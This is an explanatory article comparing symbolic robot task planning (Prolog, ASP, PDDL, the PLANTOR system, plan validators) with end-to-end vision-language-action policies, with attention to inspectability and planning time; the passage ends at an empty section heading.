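# Inspectability and planning performance of symbolic robot plans compared with end-to-end control

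## Two ways for a robot to decide what to do

Robot task planning means choosing a sequence of actions that takes a robot from its current situation to a goal. One approach is to describe the world and the robot's abilities in a formal language and have a program search for a sequence that works. The search produces a symbolic plan, which is a sequence of named actions, each with stated conditions and effects. The plan is complete before the robot moves. The other approach is to train a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands directly. Such a network is called an end-to-end policy and contains no explicit plan.

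The obvious attraction of the first design is inspectability, the extent to which a person or program can determine, from what the system exposes, what the robot will do and why. With the second design, engineers don't have to write the formal description, and the robot can handle things that are hard to describe in logic, such as cloth.

The symbolic approach is the older of the two. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described STRIPS, a problem-solving program for robot research at Stanford Research Institute, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it at a conference the following year. The robot, Shakey, had to find its way around and rearrange objects. An earlier system by Green had treated planning as pure theorem proving, and it needed a separate axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the boxes staying where they are when the robot moves. In STRIPS, the description of an action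 lists only what the action makes true and what it makes false, and everything else is assumed to stay the same. Most planning languages still work this way.

### A planning problem and a plan

*A Temporal Planning Framework for Multi-Agent Systems via LLM-Aided Knowledge Base Management* (Saccon, Tikna and colleagues, 2025) defines a classical planning problem as a tuple (F, A, I, G). F is a set of fluents, which are statements about the world that actions can make true or false, such as "block b1 is on the table". A is a finite set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, and any fluent not in the set is false. Classical planning makes the simplifying assumptions that actions take no time, the planner knows the whole initial state, and each action has exactly one possible result.

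Every action *a* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects. The effects consist of a set add(*a*) of fluents that become true and a set del(*a*) of fluents that become false, so taking *a* in state *s* gives the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if, starting from the initial state I, each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal G. A valid plan can be long or include unnecessary actions.

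Saccon and colleagues illustrate this with two blocks on a table, in a paper about PLANTOR, a planning system for teams of robots. Block b1 sits at position (1,1) and b2 at (3,1). A robot arm, a1, has to bring b1 to (2,2) and put b2 on top of it. In Prolog the initial state and the goal look like this:

```
init_state([at(b1,1,1), ontable(b1), clear(b1),
            at(b2,3,1), ontable(b2), clear(b2), available(a1)]).

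goal_state([at(b1,2,2), ontable(b1),
            at(b2,2,2), on(b2,b1), clear(b2), available(a1)]).
```

A block is clear when nothing lies on it. Both blocks finish at (2,2) because the coordinates give a position on the table and don't include height.

The arm needs an action for moving a block from one place on the table to another. PLANTOR splits each move into a start and an end, so that two arms can work at once. With the two halves merged, the action comes to this:

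```
action(
  move_table_to_table(Agent, Block, X1, Y1, X2, Y2),
  [available(Agent), clear(Block), ontable(Block), at(Block,X1,Y1)],
  [at(_,X2,Y2)],
  [agent(Agent), block(Block), pos(X1,Y1), pos(X2,Y2)],
  [del(at(Block,X1,Y1)), add(at(Block,X2,Y2))]
).
```

After the name come four lists. The first holds the fluents that must be true and the second those that must be false: no block may already occupy the target. The third holds permanent facts, for example that b1 is a block and (2,2) a position. The last holds the effects. Here is the same action in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language:

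```
(:action move-table-to-table
  :parameters (?a - agent ?b - block ?from ?to - position)
  :precondition (and (available ?a) (clear ?b)
                     (ontable ?b) (at ?b ?from)
                     (not (exists (?other - block) (at ?other ?to))))
  :effect (and (not (at ?b ?from)) (at ?b ?to)))
```

The Prolog and PDDL versions differ mostly in notation. Variables start with a capital letter in Prolog and a question mark in PDDL, and PDDL uses an explicit "exists" where Prolog uses an underscore to mean "any block". The coordinate pairs have become single named positions, and the permanent facts have become types.

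To use the action, a planner replaces its variables with concrete objects, which is called instantiation. Moving b1 from (1,1) to (2,2) passes every test in the initial state. Moving b1 to (3,1) fails, because b2 is there. A second action, for moving a block from the table onto another block, follows the same pattern except that its target must hold a clear block. Two moves then solve the problem:

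```
1. move_table_to_table(a1, b1, 1, 1, 2, 2)
2. move_table_to_block(a1, b2, 3, 1, 2, 2)
```

The first move replaces at(b1,1,1) with at(b1,2,2). The second removes ontable(b2), at(b2,3,1) and clear(b1), and adds on(b2,b1) and at(b2,2,2). This leaves exactly the six fluents of the goal, so the plan is valid. Reversing the moves would make it invalid because there is initially no block at (2,2) for b2 to land on.

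### Prolog, answer set programming and PDDL

Prolog is a programming language for knowledge representation and reasoning. A Prolog program is a logic program, a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Users pose queries, and the interpreter tries facts and rules in the order they appear. If a program lists available(agent2) before available(agent1), the query available(X) returns agent2 first. When an attempt fails, the interpreter backtracks to its last choice and tries the next option. This makes it easy to write a planner in Prolog. The planner picks an action whose preconditions hold, applies it, and repeats until the goal holds, backtracking to undo bad choices. But Saccon and colleagues warn that if "grip" and "release" come first in the program, the planner can alternate between them forever. In a robot, the facts, rules and action descriptions together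 form the knowledge base.

Answer set programming (ASP) also uses facts and rules, but the user does not pose a query and follow a chain of deductions. A program called a solver looks for answer sets, which are complete collections of statements that satisfy all the rules at once. A program can have none, one or many. Son, Pontelli and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Set Planning*, explain how this becomes planning: the programmer writes the rules so that each answer set corresponds to one plan. Some rules generate candidate actions for each time step, and constraints throw out the candidates that break a condition. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Task Planning in Robotics*, give this constraint for picking up a block:

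```
:- pickup(B,n), not clear(B,n-1).
```

It excludes every candidate in which the robot picks up block B at step n although B was not clear one step earlier. The ASP programmer also has to state that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which PDDL assumes by default. But ASP handles a wider range of reasoning, including diagnosis and conclusions that later information can overturn. Son and colleagues trace this approach to planning to a 1995 paper by Subrahmanian and Zaniolo, and the name "answer set planning" to Lifschitz in 1999. They say the basic code for a classical planner consists of ten rules and one constraint.

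PDDL is narrower than either, because it is only a language for stating planning problems. Any general-purpose planner that supports the features used in a PDDL file can read it and do the search. The committee of a 1998 planning competition created the language so that researchers could compare different planners on the same problems. In the original manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates exist, which actions are possible and what those actions do. They deliberately left out advice on how to search. A PDDL author writes one description of the domain, which contains the actions, and a separate one for each problem, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal.

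PDDL does allow some if-then reasoning through derived predicates. A derived predicate is a statement whose truth the planner computes by rules from other statements, and which no action sets directly. Jiang and colleagues use "above" as an example: block x is above block y if x is on y, or if x is on some block z that is above y. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers a tower of any height. In ASP, the same definition takes two ordinary rules.

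### End-to-end policies

The leading end-to-end policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers take a neural network that has already learned to connect images and text, and train it on recordings of robots at work until it produces motion.

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, tested an openly available VLA called π0 on a simulated arm. At each moment, the model received a command in English, two colour images of 256 by 256 pixels (one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the wrist), and eight numbers for the position, orientation and fingers of the gripper. Each action it produced was seven numbers, of which three shift the gripper slightly, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. VLAs commonly predict a short run of such actions at a time. NVIDIA calls these runs "action chunks" in the documentation of its own models,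 where each chunk is a sequence of relative joint motions.

To do the block task, a VLA receives the pictures and a sentence such as "put the first block in the middle and stack the second on it". It returns a chunk, the arm moves a little, new pictures arrive, and the cycle repeats until the blocks are in place or somebody stops it. Neither the coordinates (2,2) nor anything like move_table_to_table has to appear anywhere. If the network has learned that b1 must go first, that knowledge is somewhere in its weights, and an observer has to watch the arm to find out which block it will pick up.

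Three families of VLAs stood out in late 2026, going by what their makers have announced:

- The company Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents it as a general-purpose model that can follow new commands and recombine skills from different tasks. In October the company opened its latest models to outside developers, though Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) does not give the newest one a name.
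- Google DeepMind's most advanced VLA is Gemini Robotics 2, from July. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it can control an entire humanoid robot.
- NVIDIA's GR00T is an open model for humanoids, with version 1.7 in early access.

These systems are not purely end-to-end. Google DeepMind pairs its VLA with a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which works out the steps of a longer task and tracks progress. In π0.7, too, a high-level policy can break the task into instructions such as "open the drawer". People can read these steps, but they are not symbolic plans in the sense above, because they lack the stated preconditions and effects a program would need to confirm that the last step reaches the goal. In a neuro-symbolic system, by contrast, a symbolic planner chooses the actions, and learned networks perceive the scene or carry the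 actions out. Duggan and colleagues compared π0 with a system of this kind.

### What to ask of either design

An auditor may want to know what a robot will do, why it will do it, or what it will never do. A system may provide good information about one of these but not the others, so "Can we inspect it?" is too vague a question for comparing robots.

For the block task, the two-line plan specifies the robot's moves but not the path of its elbow during them. The conditions and effects explain why each move is included. The first move puts b1 at (2,2), which both the goal and the second move require. The conditions and effects do not explain why the planner chose this plan over another valid one. In Prolog, the reason may just be the order of the rules in the file.

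Showing what the robot will never do is harder, because a single plan is evidence about only one run, and the auditor needs a claim about every plan the system could produce. Some of these claims are easy to establish. If the knowledge base lists only three positions, for example, no plan can send a block to a fourth. Others need explicit prohibitions, which not every version of PDDL has supported. The 1998 version included safety constraints, but the subset for the 2000 competition dropped them, as ICAPS's *PDDL papers* records. The later PDDL3 added constraints on the whole course of a plan. Any such guarantee covers only the model of the world in the file, so an arm can still drop a block somewhere that is not on the list.

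One measure of performance is planning time, how long a planner takes to go from problem to plan. Jiang and colleagues compared the planning times of ASP and PDDL planners. They used planners that return optimal plans, so both sides produced identical plans and only the time differed.

A second measure is how planning time grows with the size of the problem. With one arm, two blocks and three positions, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways to instantiate the table-to-table move, excluding moves that leave a block where it is. With twenty blocks and fifty positions, there are 20 × 50 × 49 = 49,000, and the planner has to choose among them again at every step. A VLA has no comparable planning phase. A network of fixed size does about the same computation for each chunk whether the table holds two blocks or twenty, so a harder task is more likely to make it fail than to slow it down.

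The third measure, task success, is the share of attempts in which the blocks end up where they should. It differs from planning performance because a valid plan can still fail when the robot carries it out. If b1 is a few centimetres from its position in the knowledge base, for example, the gripper may miss it. Nilsson and Fikes made this distinction in 1970 when they separated an operator, which the planner applies to its model of the world, from the routine that makes the robot move. By 1972 Shakey had a separate program for each job. STRIPS produced the plan, and PLANEX supervised its execution (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972).

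Duggan and colleagues built the same separation into their experiment. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to work out the moves itself. Another received correct, optimal plans from outside, one step at a time, so its failures could not be due to a wrong plan.

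## From a Prolog knowledge base to a robot plan

The two-move plan for blocks b1 and b2 depends on a knowledge base that someone has to write, which is hard for people who don't know Prolog. In PLANTOR, the University of Trento system behind the block example, a language model drafts the knowledge base from plain English and a person corrects it. Prolog then searches for a plan, and later stages turn the plan into timed movements for one or more robot arms. *PLANTOR*, a short workshop summary by Saccon, Lamon and colleagues, lists the full 2025 paper as submitted to the journal Robotics and Autonomous Systems, but no journal version seems to have come out by December 2026.

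### Drafting and correcting the knowledge base

The user writes two descriptions. The high-level one gives the positions of the blocks, the possible kinds of move and the goal. The low-level one lists the commands the arm accepts, which here are moving to a position, gripping and releasing.

The language model first checks the two descriptions for gaps. When Saccon and colleagues removed the ability to put one block on another, GPT-4o flagged that the goal required an action the robot didn't have. They tested this check on ten pairs of descriptions, three with planted errors. GPT-4o classified all ten correctly but gave a wrong reason for one. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified only two correctly and gave a wrong reason for both.

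The model then drafts the knowledge base. It writes the permanent facts, the initial and goal states and the high-level actions, and then does the same for the arm's own actions. Finally, it writes the mappings, which are rules for turning each high-level action into a series of arm movements. Each request includes what the model has already written, along with worked examples. A person can correct the high-level part before the model starts on the low-level part. To find mistakes, the researchers loaded each draft into the planner. If the planner found no plan, they used debugging functions to see why.

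They did this for seven problems, five with blocks and two that involved building an arch. GPT-4o's high-level knowledge base was completely right in six of the seven. In the other, the action for placing the crossbeam lacked a precondition, and the robot could never have picked the beam up. The low-level knowledge base was right in only two of the seven. The remaining five contained one to four distinct errors, which took 8 to 18 edits to fix. The file that needed 18 edits had 229 predicates, so correcting a draft was still much less work than writing one. An older version of GPT-4 got nothing completely right at either level, and its low-level drafts were hardly worth repairing.

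Most of GPT-4o's low-level errors were in the mappings. Here is one of them, with the start and end of each arm action merged:

```
mapping(move_table_to_table(Agent, Block, X1, Y1, X2, Y2), [
    move_arm(Agent, 4, 4, X1, Y1),
    close_gripper(Agent),
    move_arm(Agent, X1, Y1, X2, Y2),
    open_gripper(Agent)
]).
```

The first two numbers after the agent are the place where the arm's movement begins. This mapping is supposed to work for any move across the table, yet it requires the arm to start at (4,4). A reader can spot this without running anything, because every other coordinate is a variable. The arm may well be at (4,4) before its first move, but it ends that move at (X2,Y2), so the second move would begin from the wrong place. The repair is to replace both numbers with underscores, so that the arm can start anywhere:

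```
    move_arm(Agent, _, _, X1, Y1),
```

The model had repeated the mistake in every mapping, and each mapping has a start and an end to correct, so this one mistake accounts for eight edits in one problem and ten in another.

Errors like this tend to get noticed because the planner can't find a plan. A draft that permits too much is more dangerous. If the draft omits the rule that a block must be clear before the arm lifts it, the planner will find plans more easily, and some of them will make the arm pull a block out from under another. Only someone who reads the actions or checks the plan against a better model will notice.

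A wrong goal also triggers no error. *When Prolog meets generative models* (Saccon, Tikna and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the system, in which the language model wrote only the initial and goal states. GPT-4 succeeded in eight of ten scenarios, and GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in four. The most common mistake was listing the boxes of a stack in the wrong order, which leads a planner to return a valid plan for the wrong tower.

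### Drafts by newer models

GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the nearest thing to a repeat of the test comes from the same group. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025) had language models write Prolog knowledge bases for Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. The result is a table that gives an action for every state the robot might reach, rather than a fixed sequence. GPT-4o's knowledge base was right in 13 of 15 cases and GPT-5-mini's in all 15. GPT-4o's errors were small, such as writing "ball3" where the name was "ball3_position". The paper also describes a slip in a case that its table counts as correct, so 13 may be slightly too high.

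That looks like clear progress, although these knowledge bases contained no mappings to arm movements, the part GPT-4o had handled worst in PLANTOR. The system still had no automatic error detection, and a person checked the output.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on PDDL in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*. They gave the models short descriptions of ten standard planning domains and asked for the complete set of predicates and actions. Using single drafts by GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v4-flash, a planner solved 71% and 53% of the test problems. Adding automatic correction raised the scores to 93% and 95%. In this process, a program checks the syntax, a language model looks for inconsistencies such as two names for the same fact, and two planners attempt a sample problem. If both planners fail, their error reports go back to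 the model. On Barman, the hardest domain, the corrected versions reached only 33% and 47%, but every other method tested scored zero.

"Solved" here means that the planner found a plan under the drafted rules, so a draft with a forgotten precondition can still score well. Liu and colleagues partly address this by comparing the drafts with the original domains. On average, the drafts contained 97% to 99% of the original preconditions and effects, but the comparison doesn't penalise extra preconditions or effects. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about individual problems, which can be solvable even with the wrong initial state or a subtly wrong goal.

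Language models translate goals well when the rest of the file already exists. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals that their colleagues had written in ordinary English. Accuracy ranged from 92% to 96%, and only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the right answer was to say so. Every model still produced a formal goal for two to four of these 45, which would give the robot's owner a well-formed goal that isn't what they asked for.

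Language models can also help correct faulty planning domains. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested this on 12 domains with some preconditions and effects missing and others wrongly included. They scored proposed repairs by F1, which combines the share of proposals that are right with the share of errors found. From the faulty file alone, GPT-4o scored 0.38 and GLM 5.2, a model from June 2026, scored up to 0.87. A purely symbolic repair program scored 0.49. The language models have an advantage because they can infer what an action should require from a name like "pick-up", while the symbolic program ignores names. But the symbolic program always returns a domain that passes the supplied test plans. The best language model passed 92% of those tests on average, even with the tests in its prompt, so a person still has to check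 its repairs.

### Searching depth-first

Once the knowledge base is correct, Prolog searches for a sequence of high-level actions, trying actions in file order and backtracking when it reaches a dead end. The search is depth-first, so it follows one sequence as far as it can before trying another. Before testing an action's preconditions, the planner fills in the variables from the permanent facts, also in file order.

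To avoid loops, the 2023 planner stores the states it has visited and abandons any sequence of moves that exceeds a set length. The workshop summary also mentions a length limit for PLANTOR.

The block example is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the file lists positions (1,1), (2,2) and (3,1) and blocks b1 and b2 in that order, and puts the table-to-table move before the stacking move. Suppose also that each move is a single action and the limit is two moves.

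1. The planner first tries to move b1 from (1,1) to (1,1), which fails because the target is occupied. It tries b2 from (1,1), which fails because b2 isn't there. The third combination moves b1 from (1,1) to (2,2), and this one works.
2. The next legal move takes b1 back to (1,1). That recreates the initial state, so the planner rejects it.
3. The next one takes b2 from (3,1) to (1,1). It is legal, but both moves are now gone and the goal doesn't hold. The planner backtracks.
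4. No other table-to-table move is possible, so the planner reaches the stacking action. Putting b1 on b2 would be legal but wouldn't achieve the goal. Putting b2 on b1 achieves it.

With a limit of three moves, the same search returns a worse plan. In step 3 the planner still has a move left, so it leaves b2 at (1,1) and continues from there. The resulting plan moves b1 to (2,2), moves b2 unnecessarily to (1,1), and then stacks it. The plan is valid and each line is easy to read, but the extra move comes only from the order of the file and the length limit.

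### From moves to a schedule

PLANTOR next applies the mappings. For the two-block plan, leaving out the separate starts and ends, the result is:

```
move_table_to_table(a1, b1, 1, 1, 2, 2)
    move_arm(a1, 1, 1)
    grip(a1)
    move_arm(a1, 2, 2)
    release(a1)
move_table_to_block(a1, b2, 3, 1, 2, 2)
    move_arm(a1, 3, 1)
    grip(a1)
    move_arm(a1, 2, 2)
    release(a1)
```

Splitting the work into two levels keeps the search small, because Prolog only has to choose among whole moves. The arm movements follow automatically. PLANTOR checks the conditions of each arm movement when adding it to the plan, for example that the arm is where the movement begins. In the paper's pseudo-code, though, the plan stays unchanged if those conditions fail. Read literally, this would drop the movement without warning.

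So far the plan is a strict sequence, which wastes time if there are two arms. PLANTOR therefore works out which actions really depend on each other. An earlier action *x* enables a later action *y* if, for some fluent *l*, either

- *y* needs *l* to be true and *x* adds it, or
- *y* needs *l* to be false and *x* deletes it.

In the example, b2 can go on top of b1 only when b1 is clear. The start of the first move makes clear(b1) false and its end makes it true again, so the end of the first move enables the start of the second. PLANTOR also adds links that keep the arm movements between the start and end of the move they belong to. It leaves out dependencies that exist only because two moves use the same arm, since it has not yet made its final choice of arm for each move.

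A mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, determines which arm performs each action and when. It minimises the time at which the last action finishes, subject to the causal links, limits on how long each action takes, and the rule that an arm can do only one thing at a time. The two-block tower gains nothing from this optimisation because the second move has to wait for the first.

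Saccon and colleagues therefore change the task so that b1 moves from (1,1) to (1,2) and b2 from (3,1) to (3,2). The two moves no longer depend on each other. One arm still has to make them in turn, but with two arms, a1 can carry b1 while a2 carries b2.

The integer program improves the timing and the division of labour, but it does not change the list of actions from Prolog. If the search has sent b2 on a detour, the schedule will still include that detour.

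### Behaviour trees and the arch

The schedule is a graph of action starts and ends, with minimum and maximum times between them. PLANTOR converts it into a behaviour tree, which is a robot program arranged as a tree. The leaves are actions, such as closing the gripper, and conditions, such as whether the arm is free. The nodes above them control the order. A sequence node runs its children one after another, and a parallel node runs them at the same time. Execution begins with a signal, called a tick, that passes from the root down to the leaves. Each node that receives a tick runs and reports that it has succeeded, has failed or is still running.

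PLANTOR converts the graph into a tree by creating a sequence node where an action has one successor and a parallel node where it has several. An action with more than one predecessor waits for all of them. PLANTOR stores the tree as an XML file that ordinary robot software can run and a person can open. However, the tree contains only the arm movements. Its commands for moving, gripping and releasing specify an arm and perhaps a position, but no block. A reader can see that arm a1 will grip something at (3,1), but needs the high-level plan to learn that the object is block b2 and that it had to wait for b1.

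For the physical demonstration, the researchers used two arms from Universal Robots, a UR3e and a UR5e, with different grippers. The task was to build an arch from three blocks, one for each pillar and one for the crossbeam. They placed the blocks on the table and gave PLANTOR a description with their coordinates. PLANTOR produced a behaviour tree, and the two robots built the arch.

This shows that the whole chain can work on real hardware. It is weak evidence of reliability, because Saccon and colleagues report neither the number of attempts nor the success rate. The text also supplied the coordinates, so the robots didn't have to find the blocks. PLANTOR doesn't check whether the arms can physically make the movements in a plan, so Saccon and colleagues warn that a plan that looks correct may be impossible to carry out.

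### How long planning takes

On a laptop, the search took 31 milliseconds for a 2-step plan, 1.6 seconds for a 4-step plan and 23 seconds for an 8-step plan. These steps probably count the start and end of each move separately, so the longest plan would have only four moves. Every other stage was quick. Adding the arm movements took less than half a millisecond, and finding the causal links took less than three milliseconds. The integer program and the conversion to a behaviour tree together took 0.26 to 0.40 seconds, probably mostly spent starting the optimisation software.

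Plan length isn't the whole story. Four of the seven problems had 6-step plans, and the search took 0.08, 0.5, 2.6 and 39 seconds. The slowest was a problem with 20 blocks, 24 positions and three arms, in which the robots had to move and stack just three of the blocks. The researchers ran it again with fewer objects in the knowledge base:

| Positions | Blocks | Search for high-level plan | Integer program and behaviour tree |
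|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0.02 s | 0.28 s |
| 19 | 5 | 0.13 s | 0.27 s |
| 24 | 5 | 0.23 s | 0.27 s |
| 24 | 10 | 2.8 s | 0.27 s |
| 24 | 15 | 12.5 s | 0.28 s |
| 24 | 20 | 39.1 s | 0.28 s |

Saccon and colleagues write that the planner failed to solve the full 20-block problem within the one-minute limit, but the last row of their table shows that it found a plan in 39 seconds. They don't explain the difference. Some of the total times in the table are shorter than the search times they are supposed to include, so the columns must come from separate runs. Variation between runs could explain the time-out, although it would have to be large.

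The steep rise is expected for an uninformed search, which has no estimate of how close a state is to the goal. With a single arm, 24 positions and every block in its own place on the table, five blocks allow 115 legal first moves, of which 95 (5 × 19) move a block to a free position and 20 (5 × 4) put one block on another. Twenty blocks allow 460, of which 80 (20 × 4) are moves to a free position and 380 (20 × 19) are moves onto another block. That is four times as many first moves and roughly 64 times as many sequences of three moves. The measured time rose by a factor of 169. Prolog also spends time on combinations that it tries and rejects, and their number grows too.

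Seventeen of the 20 blocks have nothing to do with the goal, but the planner moves them around because they come up in the file. Swapping two lines of facts can also change how long the search takes, since a good first move may be near the top of the list or near the bottom. The integer program is not affected by either problem because it receives only the few actions already in the plan, however many blocks are on the table.

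In Saccon and colleagues' table, extra blocks appear to slow the planner more than extra positions do. With five blocks, going from 9 to 19 positions made the search about seven times slower. With 24 positions, going from 10 to 20 blocks made it 14 times slower. The likely reason is stacking, since each new block is both another thing to move and another place to put things. Saccon and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that extra positions slow the planner more because every move involves two positions.

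For larger problems, they suggest handing the search to an existing PDDL planner. They expect this to be faster but to make the knowledge base less explainable.

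## What can be checked before the robot moves

A plan that took a long time to find can still be quick to check. A plan validator is a program that simulates a symbolic plan step by step and reports any unmet condition or missed goal. The same validator can check the plan whether it came from Prolog, a PDDL planner, a language model or a person.

### Simulating the plan

The validator needs the initial state, the action descriptions, the goal and the plan. If actions take no time, the whole algorithm fits in a few lines:

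```
s := initial state
for each action a in the plan, in order:
    if some precondition of a does not hold in s:
        report the step and the precondition, and stop
    s := (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
if every goal fluent is true in s:
    report "valid"
otherwise:
    report the missing goals
```

Here is the two-block plan with its steps swapped:

```
1. move_table_to_block(a1, b2, 3, 1, 2, 2)
2. move_table_to_table(a1, b1, 1, 1, 2, 2)
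```

In the initial state the arm is available, and b2 is clear, on the table and at (3,1). The stacking move also needs a clear block at (2,2), and b1 is still at (1,1). The exact wording depends on the tool, but the report comes to this:

```
Step 1 failed: move_table_to_block(a1, b2, 3, 1, 2, 2)
Unmet precondition: at(Other, 2, 2) and clear(Other)
```

The validator stops there and does not check the second move. If the plan instead lacks the stacking move, its one remaining step runs without error, and the validator reports two unmet goals, at(b2,2,2) and on(b2,b1).

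A schedule for two arms needs a few more checks because actions can overlap. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) treat the start and end of each action as separate events and simulate them in chronological order. Between events, their validator also tests the conditions that must hold while an action is running, such as a lift's doors staying closed while it moves. It rejects a schedule if simultaneous events interfere, for example when one changes a fluent that is a precondition of the other.

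### Checking is cheaper than searching

The validator makes roughly *n* × *k* look-ups for a plan of *n* actions with at most *k* preconditions and effects each, so a plan twice as long takes about twice the time to check. The planner's work can grow exponentially with plan length. PLANTOR's 20-block problem has about 460 legal moves at each step, which gives almost 100 million sequences of three moves, while checking any one of them takes three steps.

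Plans with durations are also much harder to find than to check. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) notes that temporal planning is EXPSPACE-complete in general, so the memory a planner needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator took at most a second to check each plan in their tests.

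Longer plans take longer to check, though, and some problems have no short plan. The Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, so the validator must simulate over a million steps.

Checking a plan takes little computation, so it is practical to let an unreliable source propose plans. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025) describes one such system, in which a language model corrects its plan using the errors that a symbolic validator finds. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) measured how much such feedback can help. Their program builds a simulation from a robot's map of its surroundings, runs the language model's plan in it and reports unmet preconditions, such as holding a knife before slicing an onion. A second language model, the judge, then looks at what changed and decides whether the plan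 did what the user wanted.

On five tasks with five runs each, GPT-5's first plans succeeded 24% of the time. After up to five rounds of feedback, this rose to 88%. GPT-5 Mini's success rate rose from 8% to 48%. These gains come from the precondition checks and the judge together, and the judge was needed because a plan can pass every precondition check and still fail the task. One plan left a pepper on top of a cooler instead of inside it. Every action had worked, and there was no formal goal to test because the user had given the task in English.

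### Can the validator be trusted?

Most planning competitions use VAL, the standard validator, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004. Abdulaziz and Koller argue that a validator should add trust by being much simpler than the planner. They think VAL falls short because it implements the complicated rules for temporal plans in C++, where mistakes are hard to spot.

Their alternative extends Abdulaziz and Lammich's 2018 validator for classical plans. For this version, they wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, and proved that their algorithm accepts a plan exactly when it meets the definition. Isabelle accepts a proof only if a small core program can confirm every inference, so an auditor can read the definition and mostly ignore the code. One exception is the PDDL file parser, which has not been proved correct.

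The verified validator agreed with VAL on every plan tested, all from the 2014 planning competition's domains. It was consistently slower, but it took less than a second, so the difference hardly matters. The agreement suggests that VAL is reliable on ordinary problems. The validator's correctness proof is most useful for unusual plans that no test set includes.

### Rules that hold throughout the plan

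The goal only concerns the final state, but a safety rule usually has to hold throughout the plan. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that this logic suits robots because a robot's behaviour can be treated as a sequence of states, and a formula describes which sequences are acceptable.

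Suppose b2 must never be at (1,1). In temporal logic the rule is □ ¬at(b2,1,1), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The validator already computes every intermediate state, so it only has to look for at(b2,1,1) in each one. The two-move plan passes, but the three-move plan from the depth-first search fails because its second move puts b2 at (1,1), even though the plan reaches the goal. This check covers only the states between actions, so the arm could still carry b2 over (1,1) during a move.

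An auditor can try to show that the robot will never break the rule by making the forbidden situation the goal and proving that no plan reaches it. This takes more computation than validating a single plan, because the auditor must rule out every possible plan. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, note that planners are typically not very good at this and suggest model checking, a family of methods for exploring all the states a system can reach. Another approach is to have the planner produce a certificate, a proof that a separate checker can confirm. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) applies this approach to plans whose actions have durations.

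Engineers can also verify behaviour trees, the format PLANTOR sends to the robot. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a tool for this. But PLANTOR's trees don't name the blocks, so engineers have to check any rule about block b2 on the high-level plan.

### Why this action and not that one?

Fox and colleagues list questions that a planner should be able to answer, including why it chose a particular action. Sometimes the reason is that a later action depends on it, as stacking b2 depends on moving b1. In a short plan, the person asking can probably see that already and is asking because they would have done something else. A useful answer then shows that their alternative has a flaw, or at least that the planner's choice is no worse.

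Krarup and colleagues built a system that lets a user compare a plan with an alternative they suggest. The system turns the suggestion into a constraint, adds it to the PDDL file and runs the same planner again. To force an action into the plan, for instance, it adds a fluent that only this action makes true and includes that fluent in the goal. The plan validator VAL checks the new plan against the original file, and the user sees both plans side by side.

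Suppose someone asks why the arm moves b1 first rather than b2. With only three positions and the two kinds of move, the shortest plan that starts with b2 is this:

1. Move b2 to (2,2).
2. Move b2 back to (3,1).
3. Move b1 to (2,2).
4. Put b2 on b1.

That is four moves instead of two, which is a good reason to start with b1. It also shows a weakness that Krarup and colleagues acknowledge. The planner can satisfy the constraint by taking the suggested action and immediately undoing it, which may not be what the user wanted.

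In a study of what people ask about plans, 15 participants saw plans from three scenarios and asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the 168 were requests for a comparison with some alternative. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all. The study is small, but it suggests that replanning answers the kind of question people have.

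Comparing plans does not show how the planner made its choice. In a 2020 survey that Krarup and colleagues cite, Chakraborti and colleagues separate explanations based on the model from explanations of the algorithm. For example, comparing plans won't show that Prolog picked a move because it came first in the file.

Sometimes no plan can achieve every goal. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain such failures by finding the smallest sets of goals that can't be achieved together. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. The system can answer that the parent would need to cancel the match to have time to cook. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggested ones.

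### Querying the knowledge base

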